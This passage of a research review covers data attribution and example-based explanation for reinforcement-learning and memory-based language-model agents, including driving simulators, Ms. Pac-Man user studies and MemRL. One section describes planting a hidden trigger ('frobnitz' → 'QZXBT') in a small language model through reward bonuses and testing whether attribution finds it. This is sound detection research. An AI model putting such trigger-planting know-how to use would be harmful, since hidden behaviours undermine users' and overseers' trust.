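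Two groups repeated the work in 2024, and both had to rewrite much of the code. Abdel Sadek, Nulli and colleagues (2024), in *'Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories'*, found partial support for the claims that removing trajectories lowers the agent's estimated value, that trajectories in a cluster show similar behaviour, and that distant trajectories influence decisions. They could not support the claim that people correctly identify the credited trajectories, because the original study was too limited. Feng, Bot and colleagues (2024), in *Reproducibility Study of "Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories"*, were more positive about the method, but people in their larger human study found the explanations harder to interpret as the environments became more complex.

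### Attribution while the agent is still learning

Retraining becomes much harder to interpret when an agent gathers its own data, because each experience changes the policy, which then changes what the agent experiences next. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Snapshot of Influence*, avoid this feedback loop by analysing each round of training separately. They study proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used method in which the agent collects a batch of experience with its current policy, updates its network on that batch, and repeats.

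To explain why the agent came to favour action *a* in state *s*, Hu and colleagues give each record $z_i$ in the batch a score,

$$I_i = \sum_j \nabla_\theta \log \pi_{\theta_j}(a \mid s)\cdot \nabla_\theta L(\theta_j, z_i),$$

where *L* is the training objective, $\theta_j$ are the network's weights at update *j*, and the sum covers the updates that used the record. The first gradient is the change in weights that would make the action more likely. The second is the change that the record asks for. If the two point the same way, the record gets a positive score.

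They followed these scores in a highway simulator as a car learned to slow down when it was close behind another vehicle. At first, the most influential records were those in which slowing down had gone better than expected, or another action had gone worse, in almost any state. Later, the most influential records came from situations that resembled the target one. Near the end of training, most scores were close to zero and noise dominated.

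Hu and colleagues also measured this shift directly. They gave each pair of records a weight $w_{ij}$ that grows with the similarity of their states, and calculated

$$\frac{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,(\tilde I_i-\tilde I_j)^2}{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}},$$

where $\tilde I_i$ is the rescaled score of record *i*. The result is low if similar records have similar influence. It was high early in training and then fell sharply. A display of similar past moments would therefore have missed many of the experiences that first taught this car to slow down, and would have come closer to the truth later on.

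Hu and colleagues tested a second version of the scores, which rates records by their effect on reward. When they deleted the records with negative scores and repeated the round, performance usually improved. Doing this throughout training let agents match the peak performance of standard training in 20% to 67% fewer rounds, whereas deleting records at random made learning worse. These results are some evidence that the reward scores measure a real effect, but they don't support the scores that explain a single action.

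Looking at one round also leaves out a record's later effects. *RL-IF* (2026) objects that the effect of one training experience can spread through later updates and, in principle, through the data the agent later collects. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their scores have no clear counterfactual meaning, so a high score doesn't show that the finished agent would have acted differently without the record.

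### Replaying a driving agent's mistakes

For a simple enough agent, we can calculate exactly the effect of removing an experience from its training log. Irfan, Khatim and Arief (2026), in *D'BEAST*, did this for a car in the CARLA driving simulator and asked whether its bad experiences explain its decisions. They count a recorded step as a bad experience if something went wrong, such as a collision, a failure to yield to a pedestrian, or a wheel over the edge of the lane. The penalty is 100 for leaving the road, which also ends the episode, and 1 for minor hazards.

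The car has no neural network. Every 0.2 seconds, it describes its situation with seven coarse features, including its speed, its position in the lane and the distance to any obstacle. It then looks up the values of nine actions in a table and takes the action with the highest value. During training, each step updates one entry of the table:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\Big[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\Big].$$

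Here *s′* is the next state, α is the size of the update, and the term with γ drops out when the step ends the episode. The table depends only on its starting values and the sequence of updates, so Irfan and colleagues can replay the log and get exactly the same table. They can also replay it with some updates changed. One version leaves out the bad experiences. Another still includes the car leaving the road and the episode ending, but removes the penalties.

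They trained the car in six stages, each starting from the previous stage's table, and tested it from 40 new starting positions. The table shows how many times each version reached its goal.

| Training stage | Trained car | Without bad experiences | Without their penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight road | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Turn | 38 | 40 | 40 |
| Loop | 40 | 27 | 9 |
| Parked vehicle | 38 | 39 | 38 |
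| Pedestrian | 34 | 32 | 10 |
| Full task | 33 | 0 | 0 |

In the full task, the car drives a 232-metre loop with four right turns, a parked vehicle and a pedestrian who may cross. It reached the goal from 33 positions, but never when its bad experiences or their penalties were removed. Removing them made almost no difference in three of the earlier stages, so the car did not depend on its bad experiences at every stage.

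Removing only the penalties did at least as much harm in every stage where the results clearly differed. This may be because a dangerous action can also move the car along the road. If the car's memory keeps the progress but not the penalty, the action may look better than if the memory had no record of the experience.

The bad experiences made up about 22% of the updates in the full task, and deleting that many ordinary updates might also have ruined the driving. Irfan and colleagues note that they didn't run this comparison. Their analysis of individual decisions is stronger evidence than these totals because it changes far less of the log.

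### Which experiences made the car reject an action

Irfan and colleagues chose decisions to explain from runs in which the trained car succeeded and one of the altered versions failed. They went back from the failure to the last moment, within the final two seconds, at which the trained car would have acted differently. They then asked why the trained car preferred its own action to the failing version's action, called the foil. Counting repeated situations only once, they had 47 such decisions.

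For each decision, they searched for the smallest group of bad experiences that would change the trained car's choice if they removed the group or its penalties. They found such a group in all 47 cases. In 46, the car switched to the foil, and in 25, a single bad experience was enough. Changing the same number of bad experiences from elsewhere in the log never altered the decision, as we would expect from an agent that stores its values in a table.

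At one junction, the trained car braked and steered left instead of accelerating straight ahead. In training episode 435, it had accelerated straight ahead in the same state and left the road, which lowered the value of that action from 41.65 to 32.53. The trained car's margin in favour of braking and steering left was 6.14. When Irfan and colleagues removed that one experience, accelerating straight ahead led by 1.49. When they removed only the penalty, the car still braked and steered left, but the margin fell to 0.48.

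The experience's full effect on the margin was 6.14 + 1.49 = 7.63. The penalty accounts for 5.66 of this, and the rest of the experience, including the fact that the episode ended there, accounts for the remaining 1.97. We couldn't separate these two effects by looking at a retrieved picture of the car leaving the road.

In 29 of the 46 groups, the responsible experiences were earlier attempts at the foil in the same state, which had ended with the car off the road, on the edge of its lane or partly in the oncoming lane. In 15 groups, they came from the state the foil leads to. The remaining two groups contained all the bad experiences in the state being explained.

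A display that showed only the best precedent for the chosen action would omit the failed attempts behind those 29 decisions. At the junction, it might show an occasion when the car braked, steered left and got round safely, but not episode 435, even though the car would have accelerated straight ahead without that episode. The racing planner's full shortlist could include such failures if they were among the ten nearest moments. In the 15 other groups, the trouble came one step later, so a search for states like the present one could show at most the harmless moment before it, perhaps with a low score.

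Irfan and colleagues searched only the state in question and the states reached by the chosen action or the foil, so the counts don't show that responsible experiences always lie this close to the decision. The search would have missed any smaller group further away. Ordinary experiences mattered too. In 26 of the decisions, the log also contained unpenalised attempts at the foil in the same state, and removing those changed the car's choice 6 times.

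Irfan and colleagues then checked whether the explained decisions affected the driving. In nine valid runs, a failing version drove up to the explained moment, and then the trained car took over. The trained car reached the goal three times. In the other six runs, it took over one to four steps before leaving the road, too late to recover. With the responsible experiences removed, it failed all nine times, in the same way as the failing version.

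On the full task, the median gap between the values of the best and second-best actions was only 0.009, so small changes to the log would probably change many choices. Four of the 47 decisions were exact ties, which the program broke by taking the first action on a fixed list. In five, the car had never tried the action it chose. Irfan and colleagues trained each stage only once, so we don't know whether another run would give similar results.

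The method also needs a table, because changing one entry leaves most of the others untouched, while one update to a neural network can alter its output in every state. Some different physical situations share an entry because the seven features don't distinguish them, so an "earlier attempt in the same state" may have looked rather different on the road.

### Replaying the log is not the same as learning again

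When we remove episode 435 in a replay, every later step stays as it was in the original log. If the car could instead learn again from that point, it might soon accelerate straight ahead at the same junction, leave the road and learn the same lesson in episode 440. A single accident can therefore look indispensable in a replay even if the car would have had another one soon afterwards.

Rege (2026), in *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning*, works out the difference mathematically. Take one experience and slightly increase its weight in training. If the learner then goes on to collect new data, the total effect on its final performance is

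$$I_{\text{new data}} = \mathbb{E}\big[I_{\text{replay}}\big] + \sum_c \dot Q(c)\,F(c).$$

The first term is the average effect when the later data stay fixed. Replay leaves out the second term, in which *c* ranges over the possible futures, $\dot Q(c)$ is how quickly the probability of future *c* changes with the weight of the experience, and *F*(*c*) is how well the learner performs at the end of that future.

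The missing term can reverse the conclusion. Rege proves that even with just two actions and two rounds, replay can make a helpful experience appear harmful on average. This can happen when a bad result prompts the learner to try something better next. Rege also proves that even perfect knowledge of every possible replay is not enough, in general, to calculate the true effect.

The gap becomes small if the learner changes slowly. In the two-action problem, it shrinks with the square of the learning rate, as long as the learner keeps trying both actions. D'BEAST doesn't fit that description well, because the car's first update of a table entry has size 1 and replaces the old value completely, the tenth has size 0.25, and the hundredth is still 0.06. Irfan and colleagues say that their results concern edits to a fixed log and not retraining.

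### When gradient size does as well as attribution

Most modern agents use networks too large for exact replay, so researchers rely on gradient scores like those of Hu and colleagues. To test whether such scores can be trusted, we need a behaviour whose cause we already know. Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, planted such a behaviour in a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. The model learned to reply with the made-up word "QZXBT" whenever a prompt contained another made-up word, "frobnitz".

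Nautiyal first introduced the link with a short round of ordinary training on ten examples. Nautiyal then used group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning method in which the model writes several responses to each prompt and learns from the ones that beat the group's average. During the first 200 of 1,000 training steps, a randomly chosen half of the responses could receive a large bonus if they contained "QZXBT". A good attribution method should pick out the responses that received this bonus.

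Nautiyal tested several gradient methods on three training runs. For each run, the table shows the share of each method's highest-ranked responses that were actually rewarded.

| Ranking method | Run 0 | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best method aimed at the planted behaviour | 0.404 | 0.392 | 0.421 |
| Size of the gradient alone | 0.422 | 0.396 | 0.385 |
| Chance | 0.094 | 0.094 | 0.086 |

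The targeted methods did more than four times as well as chance, but in two of the three runs they did slightly worse than ranking training steps by the size of their gradients, which makes no reference to "QZXBT".

This happens because of how GRPO turns rewards into training signals. Each response *i* gets an advantage

$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r},$$

where $r_i$ is its reward, and $\bar r$ and $\sigma_r$ are the average and standard deviation of rewards in its group. If all four responses in a group earn 0, none of them has an advantage and the group teaches the model nothing. If one earns a bonus of 8 and the others 0, the advantages are about 1.73 and −0.58, and the model's weights change. The planted bonus created differences like these, so the steps that contained it tended to have large gradients.

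The methods therefore identified the steps at which the model learned something, but not the responses from which it learned the trigger. Among the early steps that changed the model, every method scored within about 0.03 of chance. They could hardly have done better, because Nautiyal recorded only one gradient per step, shared by all the responses in that step.

Recording a separate gradient for each response didn't produce a stable answer either. Nautiyal generated new responses from the partly trained models and measured how often a method ranked a response with the trigger word, "QZXBT", above one without it. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The raw scores were high, but by then the models used the word so often that responses containing it were also the most probable. Ranking responses by probability alone worked at least as well as any gradient method.

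After Nautiyal corrected for this, the direction of the gradient scored 0.486, 0.624 and 0.629 in the three runs, and its size scored 0.726, 0.524 and 0.737. Run 0 alone would suggest that size matters and direction doesn't, while run 1 alone would suggest the opposite. With a new batch of responses from the run 1 model, the direction score fell from 0.624 to 0.526, which is hard to distinguish from guessing.

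In all three runs, the gradient of the trigger word alone, measured where the word occurred in real responses, pointed in the expected direction. Those few tokens contribute a small part of the total gradient in a long response, so scoring short passages might work better than scoring whole responses. Nautiyal calls this a lead rather than a validated method.

The experiment covers one small model, one made-up word and one training algorithm, GRPO, which may be an especially hard case. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026), which uses gradient scores to filter training data for language models, prefers PPO because in GRPO the signal from each response depends on the others in its group. The problem with gradient size may be smaller under PPO, but Nautiyal didn't test this.

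Retraining gave clearer evidence. In an earlier, closely matched set of runs, Nautiyal removed the responses that had earned the bonus and trained the model again. The share of test prompts that triggered "QZXBT" fell by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points in the three runs, and removing an equal number of other responses had no effect. But Nautiyal knew which responses to remove because he had planted the cause, while an engineer with a misbehaving agent would first have to find the responses responsible.

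## What people learn about an agent from retrieved examples

Retraining can establish what taught an agent to behave as it does, but even a correct explanation is useful only if people learn something from it. Researchers seldom check this. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) report in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* that Milani and others found user studies in only 16 of the 74 papers they reviewed on explaining reinforcement-learning agents. Towers, Du and colleagues showed retrieved episodes to 100 people and asked them a question with a known answer.

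### How the method finds a clip

The episodes came from the Dataset Similarity Explanation, a method described by Towers (2025) in *Explaining the Future Context of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents' Decision-Making*. It makes short videos of what an agent did in situations like the present one. To explain an Atari agent's behaviour in a frame *ô*, the program needs an encoder *E* and a recording of the agent's play, with frames $o_1,\dots,o_L$ and the action in each. It then takes four steps.

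1. It encodes the present frame and every stored frame.
2. It finds the stored frame with the closest code, $i^* = \arg\min_i \lVert E(o_i)-E(\hat o)\rVert$.
3. It plays the recording from that frame for the next *n* steps.
4. It rules out all frames within *n* steps of the match and searches again for another clip.

With *n* set to 50, a match at frame 12,000 rules out frames 11,950 to 12,050. Without this masking, the next match would probably be frame 12,001, and the viewer would watch almost the same clip twice. Towers shows more than one clip because the game and the policy both involve chance, so the agent may act differently from similar positions.

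The encoder works on the activity of a hidden layer in the agent's network, so two frames count as similar if they produce similar activity in that layer. Some of that activity may not affect the agent's action.

The method retrieves clips post hoc, so deleting the whole recording would not change how the agent plays. A clip is therefore evidence about how the agent tends to behave in such situations, and user studies of these clips apply to agents with built-in retrieval only by analogy.

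The analogy is weak in one respect, because Towers assumes that an agent will behave as it did in similar situations before. That is reasonable for a network that has stopped learning, but less so for the racing planner, which may switch to a different recording after a single step. The network agent's clips could therefore be a better guide to its next few seconds than the planner's recording is to the planner's, even though the clips played no part in the network's decision.

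### Which explanations people preferred

Towers first tested the clips on 26 student volunteers, using agents that played Breakout, Space Invaders and Seaquest. The program searched 60,000 stored pairs of frames and actions, and each explanation was two five-second clips. The students also saw two kinds of saliency map, which mark the parts of the screen that most affect the agent's action. They rated four statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree): that they understood how the agent worked, that the explanation had enough detail, that it was satisfying, and that they could predict the agent's next action.

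The clips received an average rating of 3.5, compared with 2.5 for the saliency maps. When students compared two explanations of the same frame, they preferred the clips to a saliency map 63% of the time on average. Ratings of the clips varied more than ratings of the saliency maps, so people probably found some clips unhelpful despite the higher average.

The preference figures may rest on very few answers, perhaps from only six people per comparison. Every percentage in the detailed results is a multiple of one sixth, such as 17%, 33% or 67%, and most of those figures would be impossible with 26 answers.

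A more basic problem is that the survey measured what students liked. Agreeing with "I can predict the agent's next action" doesn't show that a student can predict it. Towers acknowledges that none of the questions tested whether the students understood the agent or could use the explanation.

In the same survey, Towers also tested videos that illustrated the agent's current "skill", a category assigned by a program that grouped similar stretches of play. Students preferred these videos to the saliency maps 87% of the time, but a separate analysis of Breakout found that the categories were not very coherent. Stretches with the same label often had no more actions in common than stretches with different labels. The videos may therefore have seemed plausible without accurately reflecting how the agent made its decisions.

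### Identifying an agent's goal

The study by Towers and colleagues replaced opinions with a test. They trained four agents to play Ms. Pac-Man, in which the player moves through a maze eating dots while ghosts give chase. Eating an energy pill turns the ghosts blue for a while, and the player can then eat them. The agents differed in what earned them reward:

- The dot eater received 1 for every dot.
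- The hunter received 1 for every energy pill and every blue ghost it ate.
- The survivor received 0.5 for every time step it stayed alive.
- The life loser received −0.5 for every time step it stayed alive, so it did best by dying quickly.

Participants saw a frame from the game and an explanation of one agent's behaviour, and picked which of the four goals the agent was pursuing. Each participant answered four questions with each of four kinds of explanation, in random order. The explanations were the retrieved clips, a forecast of the agent's rewards over the next 40 steps, a description of its next action, and a saliency map.

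Towers and colleagues used 20 frames and produced explanations of all four agents for each, so people couldn't work out the answer from the frame alone, and random guessing would be right 25% of the time. The four agents, four methods and 20 frames made 320 different questions, and five people answered each one.

| Explanation | Correct answers | People with at least 3 of 4 right | Average self-rated understanding (1–5) |
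|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved clips | 53.0% | 44 | 3.56 |
| Reward forecast | 34.9% | 9 | 3.01 |
| Next action | 28.7% | 8 | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 5 | 3.23 |

With the clips, 33 of the 100 people got three answers right and 11 got all four. If everyone had guessed, we would expect about five to get at least three right, and the results with the other methods were close to that.

The clips were also the only explanation that clearly beat guessing for every agent. People who saw the reward forecast did better than chance overall, but mainly because they recognised the life loser 50.5% of the time. It was the only agent with negative rewards, so they could identify it by the minus sign. For the other three agents together, they were right about 30% of the time. People who saw only the next action recognised the survivor 46.5% of the time, but they also chose "survive" for many of the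 other agents.

### Where the clips misled people

Even with the clips, people got nearly half the answers wrong. The following table, from the thesis, shows how often they chose each goal after watching.

| Agent | Chose "eat dots" | Chose "eat pills and ghosts" | Chose "lose a life" | Chose "survive" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dot eater | 41 | 46 | 3 | 9 |
| Hunter | 14 | 69 | 8 | 9 |
| Life loser | 7 | 28 | 45 | 21 |
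| Survivor | 13 | 10 | 19 | 58 |

Accuracy ranged from 40.5% for the dot eater to 69.3% for the hunter. People mistook the dot eater for the hunter more often than they identified it correctly. Towers and colleagues attribute errors like this to overlapping strategies. A few seconds of play may well contain dots, pills and ghosts, whichever the agent is pursuing.

The hunter's high score overstates how well people recognised it, because part of the score comes from their readiness to choose "eat pills and ghosts" for any agent. They chose it in 153 of the 400 answers, and only 45% of those choices were right. They chose "lose a life" only 75 times, but were right 60% of the time.

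The most surprising errors are the 40 answers in which people thought the life loser was trying to survive or the survivor was trying to die. One likely reason is that touching a blue ghost doesn't kill the player, so the life loser should avoid blue ghosts until they change back. A clip from that period would show the agent running away from ghosts, as if it were trying to stay alive.

### How confidence related to accuracy

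Participants also rated their confidence in every answer. With the clips, they tended to be right more often when they were more confident. They were right in 31% of their "unconfident" answers and 60% of their "very confident" ones. (Four of the five "very unconfident" answers were right, but five answers are too few to mean much.) However, participants felt confident or very confident about 271 of their 400 answers, and 43% of those were wrong.

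When participants saw the description of the next action, their confidence did not indicate whether they were right. Only 21% of the 48 answers they felt very confident about were correct. They also rated their understanding almost as highly with the description (3.50) as with the clips (3.56), although their accuracy was 29% with the description and 53% with the clips. This makes the ratings from the student survey look even less reliable as evidence of understanding.

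Prior experience with AI didn't help either. Across all four explanations, participants with experience were right 33.0% of the time, compared with 36.2% for those without it. Accuracy also didn't improve during the survey, but nobody told participants whether their answers were right. An engineer who could watch what the agent did next might learn to interpret the clips better.

Towers and colleagues list several weaknesses in their study. Some participants found the survey or the explanations confusing. The researchers asked only four questions for each explanation and did not check whether people were still paying attention. The agents also sometimes played badly, which could make their goals harder to recognise. Better instructions might have raised the scores, possibly more for the technical explanations than for the videos.

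### Whether similarity made the difference

People learned something from the clips, but the results don't show that retrieval was responsible. Watching an agent play for a few seconds may be enough to get an idea of what it is trying to do, and none of the other three explanations showed the agent playing. Towers and colleagues didn't include a control in which people watched randomly chosen clips of the same agent. If random clips had also led to 53% accuracy, the search for similar moments would not have improved accuracy.

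Random clips might even have worked better for this task. Suppose the question is about the life loser at a moment when the ghosts are blue. A search for similar moments will tend to find others with blue ghosts, in which the agent again runs away. A random clip could show it heading straight for an ordinary ghost, which would reveal its goal at once. People may therefore learn more about an agent's general aims from varied examples than from similar ones.

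Another useful comparison would be to let the agent continue from the frame in question and show people what it does. This is easy in a video game, and people would see the agent's actual behaviour instead of a guess based on an earlier episode. Retrieved clips would then be most valuable where nobody can rerun the situation, such as after an accident with a real robot.

Knowing an agent's goal may not be enough to explain its action. If the dot eater reaches a junction with dots on both sides and turns left, a participant who correctly identifies its goal as eating dots still can't say why it didn't turn right. That would require knowing how the network valued the right turn. Two clips of similar junctions might both show left turns, which would suggest that the agent usually goes left there but wouldn't explain why.

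Goal identification tests whether people can tell what the agent is trying to achieve over many steps, which a single precedent often fails to convey. Towers and colleagues present the task as a simulation of debugging, but developers normally know which reward they used and often want to find out why the agent is doing something else. The study didn't ask participants to find a fault, predict the next move or explain a choice between two actions, so it doesn't show whether clips help with any of those tasks.

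### When similar cases reveal a program's mistakes

Researchers have studied one of these tasks, finding faults, more carefully with classifiers than with agents. A classifier's answer is either right or wrong, so they can check whether seeing similar cases helps people notice its errors. They can also measure over-reliance, the tendency to follow a program even when it is wrong.

In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) gave 26 people one of two tasks. Some judged from a short profile whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and others guessed a person's profession from an online biography. Participants first judged 16 cases alone, then saw the same cases again with a program's answer and an explanation.

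For half the cases, the explanation was a set of scores showing how much each detail contributed to the program's answer. For the other half, it was the two most similar training cases, each with the correct answer and the program's answer. The program was right in 62.5% of the cases in the study.

| Task | Alone | With feature scores | With two similar cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 61.1% | 60.6% | 71.1% |
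| Profession | 60.0% | 64.4% | 71.2% |

People who saw similar cases did better than people or the program did alone. They did more than copy the neighbours' correct answers, which would have scored only 63% on the income task and 60% on the other task. One participant rejected the program's answer of "teacher" after noticing that the biography, like those of two professors shown beside it, mentioned sophisticated art venues.

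Similar cases also led to less over-reliance. If we add up the counts that Chen and colleagues report for both tasks, participants who had been right alone when the program was wrong kept their correct answer 24 times out of 38 with similar cases, and 13 times out of 31 with feature scores. However, when participants had been wrong alone and the program was right, they accepted the correction somewhat less often with similar cases (62%) than with feature scores (71%).

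The same counts suggest why the similar cases helped. The table covers only the occasions when the program was wrong and participants saw similar cases.

| Program's answers on the two similar cases | Participants who gave the right answer |
|---|---|
| Both wrong | 20 of 23 |
| One wrong | 5 of 22 |
| Both right | 9 of 33 |

Participants mostly caught the program's mistakes when it had also misjudged both neighbours, but usually accepted its wrong answers when it had judged both correctly. The neighbours showed them how well the program had done on similar cases. That is useful evidence about whether to trust an answer, as Leake argued, but it doesn't show how the program reached it.

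The study was small, and most participants had experience with machine learning. Chen and colleagues describe the statistical analysis as exploratory. The improvement over working alone was significant for the profession task but only marginally significant for the income task. Nobody saw the program's answers without an explanation, so some of the improvement could have come from the answers themselves. The answers would not explain the advantage over feature scores, which were also shown with the program's answers.

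This kind of track record is harder to provide for an agent's memories. The Ms. Pac-Man clips weren't labelled to show whether the agent had acted well, and the return beside each of the racing planner's memories isn't a reliable measure of that either. To reproduce what helped in Chen and colleagues' study, a display would need to show whether the agent's choice in each similar situation had been a mistake.

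*Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) replaces human participants with a language model prompted to act as a participant in a study of reliance on AI. The model receives the program's answer and two nearest neighbours, each with its correct label and the program's prediction, which is the same information that Chen and colleagues gave people. This could be a cheap way to decide which displays are worth testing with people. If a language model uses the neighbours well, that shows they contain the necessary information, but a person might still overlook it.

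### When similar cases make no difference

A larger experiment found no clear benefit from similar cases. Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, asked 288 people to accept or reject loan applications. Some worked alone, some saw only a program's prediction with its confidence and accuracy, and others also received one of four kinds of explanation. One kind showed the three most similar past applications, with their differences from the current application highlighted.

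After a practice session, each participant decided on eight applications. The program was right about five of them, although participants had read that its accuracy was 83%. Neither similar cases nor feature scores significantly improved people's decisions. The effect of explanations showing what would have changed the program's decision narrowly missed Cau and Spano's strict threshold for significance.

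Unlike Chen and colleagues, Cau and Spano showed the program's prediction for each similar application but not the correct decision, so participants couldn't see whether the program had got those cases wrong. If the program predicted "accept" for three neighbours, a person may take this as support for accepting, even if all three predictions were wrong. Leaving out the correct decisions could explain the results, but we can't be sure, because the two studies also differed in their participants, tasks and number of neighbours.

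Eleven participants said the similar applications were easy to understand and quick to compare, while another eleven said the applications lacked detail or were hard to trust fully.

Cau and Spano describe a stock-trading experiment in which people followed a program's high-confidence but incorrect advice more often when they saw examples than when they saw feature scores or rules. Chen and colleagues cite a study by Wang and Yin in which examples did less than feature scores to help people judge when to rely on a program. Similar cases can therefore increase or reduce over-reliance, depending on the task and the information shown about them.

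### When less similar examples work better

Ford and Keane (2025), in *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, tested whether the nearest examples are the best ones to show. They asked 98 people to judge a network's classifications of handwritten digits in Kannada, a script the participants didn't know. Each person saw 36 digits, half of which the network had misclassified. Each digit appeared with three training examples of the digit the network had predicted.

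One group saw the nearest neighbours, which Ford and Keane found with a version of the case-based "twin" that Keane and Kenny had proposed. The other group saw examples that were typical of the predicted digit. To find these, the program gives each training image *N* a score,

$$L = \sum_i \lVert M^i \odot (N-P)\rVert^2 ,$$

and shows the three images with the lowest scores. *P* is a typical image of the digit, made by taking the median of each pixel across all the training examples. Each mask $M^i$ keeps only a region that matters for recognising that digit, and the symbol ⊙ means that the program multiplies the images pixel by pixel.

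The typical examples were further from the digit in question than the nearest neighbours were, but people did better with them. In 70% of cases they correctly judged whether the network had read the digit right, compared with 65% for people who saw the nearest neighbours, and they took about 13 seconds per digit instead of 16. They were better mainly at spotting errors, and both groups were equally willing to accept correct readings.

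Suppose the network misclassifies a badly written 4 as a 9. The nearest 9s in the training data are likely to be badly written too and may look like this 4, which makes the mistake seem reasonable. If a person sees three neatly written 9s instead, it's obvious that the 4 doesn't belong with them. The nearest neighbours may give a better idea of what caused the mistake, but they may also make the mistake harder to notice.

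The formula for *L* doesn't include the image that the network is classifying. If the program ranks all the training images of the predicted digit, as one description in the paper states, it will show the same three examples every time the network predicts a 9. Another description suggests that it first selects the image's neighbours and then reorders them. If the first description is correct, similarity to the particular case contributed nothing to the better results. A control with random clips would test the same possibility in Ms. Pac-Man.

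People's opinions again didn't match their performance, as the two groups didn't differ significantly in how helpful they found the examples or how much they trusted the system. Ford and Keane tested only one set of clean, centred images. Every participant saw examples of some kind, so the study shows that typical examples worked better than near ones, but not whether near ones were better than no examples.

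These aims would conflict in a display for the racing planner. The nearest memories are the ones the planner considered, so replacing them with typical examples would make the account of its decision less faithful. Showing typical examples separately, labelled as not used by the planner, might help a person notice that the car had mistaken one kind of bend for another.

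## Whether language-model agents act on the trajectories they retrieve

It is often unclear whether the cases a language-model agent retrieves affect its actions at all. A language model carries nothing over from one task to the next by itself, so it can keep making the same mistake. *From Storage to Experience* (Luo, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers have addressed this. Developers first stored whole trajectories, then had models check and correct them, and now increasingly have models condense many trajectories into general lessons. When a similar task arrives, the agent retrieves some of this material, and the model reads it before acting. People can read it too, so they may assume it explains what the agent did.

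### How MemRL chooses its memories

*MemRL* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent that retrieves in the same two steps as the racing planner. It finds similar memories, then ranks them by learned value. *Anatomy of Agentic Memory* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls this approach "episodic utility learning".

Each memory holds a description of a task, an account of what the agent did, and a utility, which estimates how well things go when the agent has that memory to hand. For a new task, the program drops every memory whose task is not similar enough and shortlists the most similar of the rest. It then scores each one:

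$$\text{score} = (1-\lambda)\,\hat{s} + \lambda\,\hat{Q}.$$

Here $\hat{s}$ is the similarity and $\hat{Q}$ the utility, both measured in standard deviations from the average. The agent did best with λ at 0.5, which weights the two equally. Suppose memory A is 1.2 standard deviations above average in similarity but 1.1 below in utility, while memory B is 0.1 above in similarity and 1.3 above in utility. A scores 0.05 and B scores 0.7, so the program ranks B higher, although A is more similar.

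The best-scoring memories go into the prompt of a language model whose weights never change. After the task, the program updates the utility of every memory that was in the prompt:

$$Q \leftarrow Q + \alpha\,(r - Q),$$

where *r* is the reward and α sets the size of the step. If α is 0.1, a utility of 0.5 rises to 0.55 after a success worth 1 and falls to 0.45 after a failure worth 0. A language model also summarises the new attempt, and the program stores the summary as a new memory.

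Zhang and colleagues gave each agent the same tasks ten times. The table shows how many tasks each agent completed in the last round. MemP, a rival system, also stores past procedures but doesn't learn utilities.

| Tasks | No memory | Retrieval by similarity | MemP | MemRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks (ALFWorld) | 77.7% | 88.7% | 88.5% | 94.9% |
| Operating-system tasks | 67.4% | 69.0% | 73.6% | 78.8% |
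| Database tasks | 86.0% | 91.4% | 96.0% | 96.0% |
| Programming | 48.5% | 47.5% | 57.8% | 59.5% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 35.7% | 43.0% | 52.2% | 57.0% |

Some of the improvement may come from retrieving earlier attempts at the same task. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult academic questions, an agent that could learn only from its own attempts at each question did as well as MemRL. But the memories also helped with new tasks. When Zhang and colleagues froze the memory and tested the agent on tasks it had not seen, it completed 79.4% of them on average, compared with 76.5% with retrieval by similarity and 70.9% without memory.

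### Why the ranking doesn't explain the action

Zhang and colleagues write the agent's policy as a retrieval rule μ followed by a language model *p*:

$$\pi(a \mid s, M) = \sum_{m \in M} \mu(m \mid s, M)\; p(a \mid s, m).$$

The retrieval rule gives the probability of choosing memory *m* in state *s*, and the language model gives the probability *p* of action *a* after reading that memory. A list of similarities and utilities fully explains the retrieval rule. In the racing planner, nothing else needs explaining, because *p* is 1 for the stored action and 0 for every other. In MemRL, a large neural network computes *p*, so that step needs explaining too.

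Suppose the model would act the same way whichever memory it read. Then $p(a \mid s,m)$ equals $p(a \mid s)$ for every memory $m$, and since the retrieval probabilities add up to 1, the policy reduces to $p(a \mid s)$. The log would still show a relevant memory with a high utility, even though the memory had no effect on the action.

A memory's utility doesn't show whether the model used it either. Zhang and colleagues report a correlation of 0.861 between utility and success, and success rates rise from 21.5% in the lowest range of utilities to 88.1% in the highest. But a memory that the model always ignored would also gain a high utility if the program kept retrieving it for easy tasks. Memories that share a prompt also all get the same reward, a problem they acknowledge. About 12% of the memories in the highest range record failed attempts. These may be useful warnings, or they may have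 shared a prompt with more helpful memories.

Behnam (2026) proves in *Top-k Retrieval Leaves Memory Value Undetermined* that if an agent always retrieves the same number of memories, no amount of data on its successes and failures can determine what any one memory contributes. In the simplest case, the chance of success is a baseline plus a contribution from each retrieved memory. Suppose an agent always retrieves two memories and succeeds 70% of the time with a certain pair. The baseline could be 0.4, with contributions of 0.1 and 0.2, or it could be 0.8, with contributions of −0.1 and 0, in which case one memory does harm and the other has no effect. If the contribution of every other memory is also 0.2 lower in the second account, both accounts predict the same results for every pair.

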